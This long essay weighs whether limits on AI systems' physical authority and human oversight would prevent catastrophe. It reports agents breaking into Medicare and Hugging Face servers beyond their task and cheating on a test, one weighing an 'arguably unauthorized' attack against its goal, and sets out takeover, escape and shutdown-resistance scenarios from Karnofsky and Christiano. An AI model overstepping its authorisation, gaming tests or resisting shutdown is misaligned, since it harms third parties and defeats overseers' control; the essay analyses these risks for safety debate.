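Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and found that they expect people to do things the evidence suggests they can't, such as reliably judging when an algorithm is wrong. An agency can then justify adopting a flawed tool that it wouldn't trust alone by saying that an employee will check it. When something goes wrong, the employee gets the blame, although the agency chose the tool and the supplier built it.

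Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that evidence.

The usual view is that human approval works if the conditions are good enough. According to recent research cited in *From model failure to system harm*, a clinician's presence isn't enough without the knowledge to judge the output, the mental space to think, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that a person must be able to inspect the evidence, change or reject a plan, withdraw the system's credentials and restore a safe state.

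Human approval can stop an error when the person has some time, relevant knowledge and the ability to withhold confirmation. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to assess the report. He knew that the system was new and thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he correctly reported a false alarm. An officer with less knowledge of the system might have passed the warning on.

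Green's argument is strongest where those conditions are missing, as in an office where staff have to explain why they disagree with the software but not why they agree. The reply is right that people can check some things well. Claude Code's users, for example, approved nearly every command but rejected 39% of plans. But the reply doesn't justify assuming, without testing, that oversight works in a particular workplace.

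Airports test baggage screeners by using software to insert images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures, and managers count how many the screeners find. A hospital or power company could similarly slip known errors into an AI system's recommendations, as long as software prevented them from taking effect. Zhu and Cai want such tests to record whether people notice the error, how long they take, and whether they recover from it. If operators caught only 40% of the planted errors, the organization would know that it needed other safeguards in addition to human approval.

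### When there is no time to ask

Approval takes at least a few seconds. If a remote employee takes five seconds to make a decision, a car at freeway speed travels 145 metres in that time. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) argues that a power grid may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading. Nobody can approve that in time, so people have to decide in advance what the system may do, and they can examine its records afterwards.

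The paper's attack scenario is hypothetical. The paper describes fully independent cyber defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage. In current practice, automatic responses would typically stay within the computer network, for example by blocking suspicious traffic or cutting off part of the network. Changing the logic of a protective relay or physically switching equipment would need a person's approval. Relays already disconnect faulty lines automatically, but an AI system that chose among several responses to a suspected intruder would have more discretion than the relays' fixed rules allow.

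The case for acting first depends on the cost of a false alarm. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, D the damage that immediate action would prevent, and F the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting first is worthwhile on average if

p × D > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F ÷ (D + F).

Suppose immediate action on a real alarm would prevent $20 million of damage. Cutting off part of the computer network costs $50,000 if the alarm is false, so it is worth doing if more than about 0.25% of alarms are real. Disconnecting the substation itself could black out homes and a hospital. If doing that for a false alarm costs $5 million, at least 20% of alarms would have to be real.

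Real attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. If a detector checks 10,000 events a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it produces about 365 false alarms a year. With one real attack a year, only 0.27% of the alarms are real. That probability is just high enough to justify cutting off part of the network, but far too low to justify disconnecting the substation. An attacker who understood the system might set off false alarms to make the utility disrupt its own service. With nuclear weapons, a false alarm could kill millions of people, which is a strong reason to keep a person in control even though there is little time to decide.

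An automatic response can also have a time limit. The system might cut off part of the network for ten minutes, then reconnect it unless an operator extends the isolation. This keeps a false alarm from causing a long disruption, but if the alarm is real and the operator is busy, the attacker gets back in. The utility could instead keep that part of the network disconnected until someone reviews the alarm, which protects better against attackers but makes a false alarm more disruptive. Yazdinejad and colleagues recommend setting thresholds in advance for when a person has to step in.

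When there is time to ask, the software still needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. A travel agent can leave the flight unbooked, though the traveller may lose a cheap fare. A water plant can't stop treating water while it waits, so its software might keep using the last dose that staff confirmed as safe. Approvals also need an expiry time because they can become outdated, like the trading order in Shajari's example. If a traveller accepts a $400 fare, the approval should cover only that price and expire when the offer ends.

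## Can an AI system affect the physical world without being given authority?

Spending limits and approval prompts control only what an AI system does through the connections its owner has given it. A system can also affect the physical world by giving advice that people follow, paying people to do things, or breaking into computers its owner never connected it to. To pay people, it needs some authority over money, but none over the places where they work or the machines they use.

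### People who act on advice

A chatbot can affect the physical world through the people who read its answers. They can stop taking a drug, rewire a socket or drive to another city because of something they read, and no software checks the action first. The main safeguards are the reader's own judgement and anyone else who notices, such as a pharmacist or a relative.

In 2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* published a report by doctors in Seattle about a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut table salt (sodium chloride) out of his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, then replaced the salt with sodium bromide that he bought online. Doctors once prescribed bromide as a sedative, but it builds up in the body and is poisonous. After three months the man went to hospital, convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide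 per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He stayed in hospital for three weeks.

The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't establish exactly what ChatGPT had recommended. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. Bromide is a reasonable substitute in some uses, such as cleaning, but such an answer becomes dangerous when a person applies it to food.

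*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of how often people act on a chatbot's advice, with 2,302 participants in Britain. About 75% of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later reported following its advice. Participants may have overstated how much they followed the advice, and it was rarely unsafe. But the result is good evidence that a chat-only system can have effects outside the conversation.

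Most of those people wanted advice, but a model can also change the minds of people who initially disagree with it. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Changing someone's survey answer is much easier than getting them to do something illegal or against their own interests, so the study is only weak evidence that a model could talk people into causing harm.

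The number of people who read a chatbot's advice matters as much as how persuasive the advice is. If 100 million people asked a chatbot for practical advice each week and one in 100,000 followed a dangerous answer, 1,000 people a week would act on dangerous advice, even though nearly every user would have found the chatbot safe.

### People an AI system pays

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the products, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs' employees did the physical work, such as restocking the fridge, when Claude asked. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and gave too many discounts, and the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

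Newer models did better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. The business expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped losing money. It still needed people to catch some of its mistakes. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claude offered that employee a job as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Andon Labs then gave agents larger businesses to run. In 2026 it leased a shop in San Francisco and had Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, manage it. Luna hired painters, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two people to staff the shop. At a café in Stockholm, baristas make the coffee while another of the company's agents, Mona, handles supplies. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins for the small café.

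An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't employ anyone or sign a contract in its own name. Andon Labs legally employs Luna's staff and owes them wages and a safe workplace, whatever Luna tells them to do. This protects them well because they know who their employer is and can complain to a person there.

Workers on open marketplaces may have less protection. The website RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people and book them for jobs such as collecting a parcel, taking a photograph or holding up a sign. Far more people signed up than there were jobs. A *Wired* reporter who offered to work through the site earned nothing in two days and found that many of the jobs were publicity for AI companies. The sign-ups suggest that people are willing to take instructions from software, but so far the site is weaker evidence that software employs many of them.

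The person or company that runs the agent is normally responsible for paying a freelancer and for the instructions the freelancer receives, but the freelancer may know only a username. A courier who carries a parcel across a city for an agent might not know what is in it, who wanted it moved or what other couriers are carrying. The same is true of much ordinary delivery work, though a delivery company usually has a record of the customer. A spending limit on the agent would also limit how many people it could hire, unless it earned or stole more money.

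### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures about Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicines, not to break into anything. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had just failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

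The agent read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the Australian government it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information the agent took has since become public.

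There is no sign that the breach affected anyone's treatment. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age. The breach's main effects came from people's reactions. Government analysts worked overnight to investigate, and the government announced a new AI regulator. The government also accepted advice to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its models. It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

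The delay is more worrying than the damage. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Agency staff found the email a day and a half later. If the agent had altered the published figures, officials and researchers might have relied on false data for 12 weeks.

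### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test but intended to keep them off the internet. The agents got online anyway and looked for answers to the test.

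The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They also obtained some private data and credentials for the company's internal systems, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruders tampered with public models or datasets, and the company found its published software clean. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

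None of this improved the agents' test scores. Most of them had already got the correct answers by cheating. They continued because they had wrongly inferred that the grading software also checked how they had found the answers.

The agents' written reasoning shows that a model can recognise a limit and still break it. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then weighed this against its goal.

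Neither incident moved any machinery, but OpenAI acknowledged that misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended, had begun to cause "new types of real-world impact" this year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company's statement was about another incident, in which its agents wrote to several websites.

### Why an office network is not a plant

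The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the British institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026) describes the target as the IT network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. That description includes no industrial equipment, so breaking into the network doesn't show whether the models could operate a plant.

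An intruder in a water company's office network might reach emails, bills and staff records. The equipment that controls the chlorine dose is often on a separate network. To change the dose, the intruder would have to find a way into that network and then work out which controller runs which pump. Plants may use different makes of controller, and even plants with identical equipment can label it differently, so that "pump 4" adds chlorine at one site and empties a drain at another.

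To cause a particular kind of harm, the intruder would need to know how the process responds as well as which pump is which. A random change is more likely to set off an alarm or stop the plant than to poison anyone. As in the chlorine example, the size of the pump and an independent safety system would limit the dose, and staff could switch to manual control.

Realistic tests of these barriers need physical equipment. The SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, and NATO's cyber defence centre built an exercise with nearly 70 physical industrial devices, including controllers and operator screens. Teams have to defend a power generation system while keeping it running.

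### How well the barriers have held

The best evidence comes from attacks by people, because AI systems have not caused a known disaster at a plant.

| Attack | What the intruders reached | Physical result |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian electricity companies, 2015 | Control-room systems | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours |
| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | The safety system | The plant shut down safely |
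| Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | Office computers | The company stopped the pipeline for about five days |

In Ukraine, the intruders spent months inside the companies' networks before they cut the power. Staff restored it within hours by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. This limited the damage, but it works only where a company still has people who know how to operate the equipment manually. In Saudi Arabia, the intruders used the malware TRITON to get into the safety system, but a fault in their attack made the system shut the plant down.

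The Colonial Pipeline attack shows that separating office networks from control networks doesn't always prevent physical disruption. The company shut down the pipeline itself, even though the intruders had not taken control of it, partly because managers couldn't tell how far the attack would spread. Filling stations across the south-eastern United States ran out of petrol. An AI system that reached only a company's office computers could have a similar effect if managers no longer trusted their own systems.

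There is less evidence about AI systems, and it is mixed. The industrial security company Dragos described an intruder without industrial expertise who used Claude early in 2026 in an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Claude identified a server connected to the utility's industrial systems as a valuable target, but attempts to break into it failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the control equipment.

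Tests suggest that the barrier is getting weaker. When the AI Security Institute introduced a separate simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, no model could complete it. In May 2026 the institute reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts. A simulation is simpler than a working plant with staff on duty. But the change came within months, so older results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

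Each barrier also depends partly on scarce knowledge. Few people know both how to break into networks and how to run a chemical process, but a model trained on manuals and textbooks can supply some of both kinds of knowledge. Common drivers such as Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard may also reduce the protection that comes from every site being different. Better models do much less to weaken the protection that safety valves and small pumps provide, because it doesn't depend on scarce knowledge.

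Repairs may not keep up with attacks. POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article contributed by Siemens Energy, argues that AI can exploit vulnerabilities in 15 minutes, whereas utilities take months to recover. Siemens Energy has a commercial interest in selling protection, and the 15-minute figure is for exploiting a flaw, not taking over a power station. Defenders can also use AI. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion into its systems, completing in hours what would usually take days.

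### Outages that looked like an attack

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack, although AI intrusions that summer had given people reason to suspect another. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI.

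Several failures in one week are weaker evidence of a common cause than they may seem. If large outages happened independently, at an average of one a week, five or more would fall in the same week about once every five years by chance.

Investigators need direct evidence, such as records of what an intruder did, before they can blame an AI system. Even then, finding out who is responsible can take time. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July, it had already concluded that an autonomous agent had carried it out but didn't know which model the agent used. OpenAI made the connection four days later.

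AI played an indirect part in the November outages. Organisations are hurrying to patch flaws that AI has found, and a hurried patch can break a working system. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching. Information Age reported that several Australian government websites went offline in October for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

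Patching is even harder in an industrial plant. A water company that learns of a serious flaw in its controllers may have to choose between leaving it unpatched until the next planned shutdown and stopping the pumps to fix it.

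## Would limited physical reach prevent a catastrophe?

Most of the AI systems people used in 2026 could read files, give advice or write software, and few could move anything dangerous. That makes it tempting to think that AI can't cause a catastrophe, however capable the models become. The reasoning has three premises:

1. A catastrophe requires large physical effects, such as mass deaths or the destruction of a country's infrastructure.
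2. AI systems can cause such effects only through authority that people grant them.
3. People will withhold authority where the danger is greatest.

The conclusion follows if all three are true, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false.

### Does a catastrophe have to be physical?

Nobody can kill millions of people without large physical effects. But many AI researchers also count a permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe, and that might begin without any destruction. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. In a lecture reported in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he defined an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and "call[ing] the shots" on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person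 trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people would probably die, but he would consider a takeover terrible even if everyone survived, because it would end human self-determination.

Stix and colleagues compared 12 scenarios from the research literature by how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to stop. They distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps requiring great sacrifice. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Most of the concrete scenarios they found were bounded. An AI system would need far less physical reach to cause a bounded loss of control than to kill everyone.

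### What would it take to kill everyone?

In 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied the most extreme case, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

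| Threat | What the AI would do | Could it kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads | Probably not, because people are too numerous and too spread out |
| Pathogens | Design several pathogens and spread them quickly around the world | Plausibly, if it could also reach communities that had isolated themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | Secretly arrange the production of a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases | Plausibly, because the gases last for centuries and could leave nowhere habitable |

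The second row shows why extinction is hard to cause. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer estimates that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. An AI would then have to find and kill the survivors after the society that maintained its power supply had collapsed.

The team concluded that an AI could not cause human extinction without four things: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep running without people. This supports the idea that limited physical reach protects against extinction, but Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is uncertain.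 He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics, which would limit the damage that either people or AI systems could do.

The study's result is less reassuring than it may sound, because extinction is such a high bar. A nuclear war that left a billion survivors would be the worst disaster in history, but RAND would not count it as extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that if people had permanently lost control, an AI would have no need to hurry and could deal with survivors over centuries. This objection is sound if the AI could stay in control and keep itself running all that time.

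### Can an AI gain power without a body?

The claim that AI needs authority from people is false as it stands. OpenAI's agents entered systems that nobody had authorised them to enter, and other agents have hired people to do physical work. A defender of the claim could reply that these effects were small, and that a program without a body could never do much more.

Karnofsky (2022), who later joined Anthropic, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that limited physical reach would not necessarily prevent a catastrophe. He leaves aside why AI systems might turn against people and asks whether they could succeed if they had roughly human abilities and worked together to overthrow humanity. His answer depends more on their number than on superhuman intelligence.

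Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level model would take about 10³⁰ calculations, and that running each copy would take about 10¹⁴ per second. The computers used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year (10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work). That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. The estimate is very rough, but even if each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, the same computers could still run about three million.

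People could switch off the servers, so Karnofsky's imagined AIs would first need somewhere safe to run. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them. They might also take over part of a company's data centre while appearing to do their assigned work. With a secure base, they could earn money by trading, recruit more helpers and break into other computers. They could eventually build or seize weapons. Karnofsky compares them with a huge population of skilled people on another planet who could reach Earth only through the internet, and he thinks such people would still be dangerous.

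Restricting AI to a few copies might not remove the danger. A single system that escaped could rent computers and copy itself, and it would have few other AIs to compete with. Karnofsky also doubts that competition between companies' AIs would protect people, since the AIs might cooperate against humans.

Agents have already carried out small versions of several steps in this scenario, including breaking into servers, managing shops and hiring staff. But Luna's employer was a company with human owners, and Hugging Face rebuilt its machines after the intrusion. Neither case shows that AI systems could keep property or servers for long against determined opposition. The scenario also requires millions of copies to coordinate without detection, including copies that belong to rival companies. Karnofsky expects warning signs but compares the situation to a revolution, in which scattered unrest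 can turn into open revolt before a government reacts.

A weaker version of the premise holds despite Karnofsky's objection. For now, AI systems depend on servers, electricity, money and cooperation that people can withhold. People can therefore stop a dangerous system if they notice it and act in time.

### The case that people will hold back

The most developed case for expecting caution is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that a more capable model doesn't automatically have more of it. Even if AI becomes far more advanced than it was in 2025, they expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

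Their evidence comes partly from software that affects people's lives, such as programs that predict crime or set insurance premiums. They reviewed about 50 such uses and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods, which people can inspect more easily than modern AI. Driverless cars show how slowly a safety-critical technology can develop. A game-playing program can learn from millions of simulated games in hours, but driverless cars took more than two decades to improve because each stage of testing on real roads had to be safe.

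Narayanan and Kapoor also found that many people can use a technology without relying on it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Electric motors similarly brought large gains only after factory owners had redesigned their buildings and changed how people worked, which took nearly 40 years.

These examples are good evidence that adoption can be slow, but weaker evidence that it will be careful. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own cases is a tool from Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, partly because the data showed whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals had started using the tool before they knew how badly it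 worked. They also cite new limits on automated trading as an example of good regulation, but regulators introduced them only after the market crash of May 2010. That crash lasted minutes, and societies might not get a chance to learn from a much larger disaster.

The essay describes AI's effect on real software engineering as seemingly modest, but the growth of coding agents has since made that description out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor have kept developing their theory. In February 2026 they announced a paper on measuring the gap between what agents can do and how reliably they do it. That month Kapoor also co-wrote an article that used the theory to argue that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper.

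In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how gradually jobs will change by 2035, but that AI could still change human life more than any earlier technology. We can infer from slow adoption how long people will have to prepare, but not how much authority AI systems will eventually hold.

### Why people might grant dangerous authority anyway

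Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic competition to push people to connect AI to more sensitive systems, even if they are careful at first. As models improve, an organisation that withholds authority from them gives up more and more profit or military advantage. They expect society to eventually reach what the *Playbook* calls a **state of vulnerability**, in which at least one AI system has, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and access to cause a loss of control if something went wrong.

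People could create this state of vulnerability by granting too much authority, or an AI system could create it by getting around its limits. Misalignment or a plain malfunction could then trigger a disaster. For example, a string of letters that had been very rare in training made an older language model explain the word "distribute" instead of answering the question. That was harmless in a chatbot, but an equally strange failure in a system that controlled a power grid might not be. Solving misalignment would therefore not make a state of vulnerability safe.

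Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control. But they don't estimate any probabilities, and the risk over any given period depends heavily on them. If the annual risk were 1%, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years would be about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). At 0.1%, it would be about 5%. If better safeguards halved the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total would stay below 2% forever. The *Playbook* makes a convincing case that society can't guarantee safety in such a state, but not that disaster is close to certain. It also suggests that strong monitoring, testing and emergency plans could hold off a disaster indefinitely.

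They also think some authority, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, should be off limits whatever the benefits. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's 2024 statement shows that rival governments can agree on such a limit, at least in words. Agreeing on where else the danger is greatest is harder. The *Playbook* lists AI research as a high-stakes use, alongside critical infrastructure and the military, because AI that speeds up its own development could quickly become much more capable. People have granted authority fastest in software, though few would think of a programming agent in an AI company as physically dangerous.

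*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without an attack or a malfunction. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do more of this work, and do it better or more cheaply, people will voluntarily hand it over. Each decision may be sensible for the person who makes it. But a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, and whose police and army rely on machines, would have much less reason to listen to its citizens, who couldn't stop anything it needs by holding a general strike.

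One objection is that people can keep influence without doing useful work. Retired people vote, own property and often have considerable political power. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those rights depend on courts, officials and voters who are still mostly human, and that the institutions protecting those rights might change too. Nobody can test this yet, because no country has replaced most of its human workers. The *Playbook* leaves disempowerment out of its classification because disempowerment is so uncertain. Disempowerment matters for the argument from limited reach because people would grant AI systems all the authority themselves, often in places that seemed safe.

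### Christiano's three-year warning

On 9 November 2026, Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. A constant risk of 10% a year would give about 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³). His coin-flip estimate is higher because he assumes for it that companies don't slow down, and he expects much of the risk to come later in the period.

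Christiano bases his timetable mainly on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each generation of models could help build the next one faster, leading to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. He sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of this within a year if development doesn't slow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of new mathematical results in about a month.

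Christiano fears that such systems would not do what people want because of how companies train them. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring well, which isn't the same as helping people. In a September statement covered by 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), Christiano said that this training could lead AI systems to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and cover their tracks. He thinks recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical. Testing may not reveal the danger, because models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

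Christiano also doubts that companies could stop in time. If an American company paused because its models had become dangerous, a rival country might steal them and continue developing them. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training methods until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take at least several months. He acknowledged that few people share this view and stressed that he was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's board.

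None of this requires AI systems to control many machines beforehand. Christiano told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have little chance of controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its use in the world, so rapid progress in a laboratory needn't cause rapid harm. They also reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. If they are right, people will have years to notice problems as AI spreads from one industry to another, whereas on Christiano's view an AI system could gain most of its power before it had spread far.

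His probabilities are the judgement of one well-informed person, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AI takeovers. His claim that AI research is accelerating has much better support than his estimate of what would follow. Evidence that AI can produce new mathematics and better AI does not show that it could defeat a government.

### How quickly do people grant authority?

The evidence differs greatly between industries. Payment tools for agents and Robinhood's agent accounts both spread quickly. Users or companies could grant agents authority by changing a setting, and they often thought they could limit any loss.

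AI systems have usually gained physical authority more slowly. Waymo needed permits and years of driving data, and PJM still keeps AI out of the live operation of its grid. But K-water lets AI set chemical doses at dozens of plants, using a system it developed for that one job. The record so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that uncontrolled use of language models is rare in safety-critical industries, but it doesn't support a prediction that people will withhold authority wherever an error could kill someone.

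A good test of both sides would be how a cautious organisation responds to a competitor that isn't cautious. If most grid operators or armies still refused to let general-purpose AI act alone after a rival had gained a clear advantage from it, the *Playbook*'s prediction would look too pessimistic. There have been few chances to observe this so far.

### Can people take authority back?

California and Waymo took driverless cars off freeways within days in November 2026. Google's operators could switch their cooling systems back to conventional rules at any time. These cases show that people can withdraw authority from an AI system quickly when they have a substitute. Waymo's passengers could take a slower route or call a human driver, and Google had kept its old controls.

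Withdrawing an AI system's authority would be harder once the people who could take over from it had gone. Suppose a water company runs 40 plants that each used to need four operators per shift. AI lets the company reduce that to one, and after ten years most of the others have retired. If the company then found a serious fault in the AI, it would need 120 more trained operators for the next shift (40 × 3), so it might leave the faulty system running. CISA's advice that plants preserve manual skills addresses this problem, but maintaining those skills costs money every year and helps only in an emergency.

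A sufficiently capable AI system might also resist being shut down. Christiano warned that it could recruit human allies, or set groups with different aims against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, it could spread confusion about whether AI, technology companies or the government itself was to blame, as Gibbs reports. Karnofsky imagines AIs with enough allies and weapons to make governments hesitate to attack. No AI system is known to have done this to a government. But people can disagree about a shutdown even without such interference, as they do in political disputes over ordinary technology, because those who depend on the technology have a reason to defend it.

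### Who would keep the power on?

AI systems run on chips that need electricity, cooling and eventually replacement. People mine the materials, run the chip factories and repair the power lines. Today's robots could not take over this work, since they still struggle with many household chores. An AI system that killed everyone in 2026 would very probably soon lose its power supply, with no one left to restore it.

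This protection may not last. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that a superintelligence could convert car factories to build robots, much as countries have converted factories to make weapons in wartime. He suggested that it could at first guide unskilled people through construction work by phone. This scenario is speculative, and a modern chip factory needs thousands of specialised machines and very pure materials from many countries. Robots would have to keep all of those suppliers running as well as the factory. Kokotajlo still expects strong economic and military pressure to build a robot workforce, so people might remove this protection themselves.

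Even if an AI system depended completely on human workers, that would protect people from only some catastrophes. An AI that plans ahead would have a reason not to kill everyone, but a malfunctioning one might cause a disaster that also destroyed its own power supply. A takeover also does not require replacing human workers. Dictators depend on engineers, soldiers and farmers, most of whom keep working because they need the pay, fear punishment or see no way to organise. An AI system could exploit the same motives, and an engineer who received normal wages and ordinary instructions from a power company might not know that an AI was in charge.
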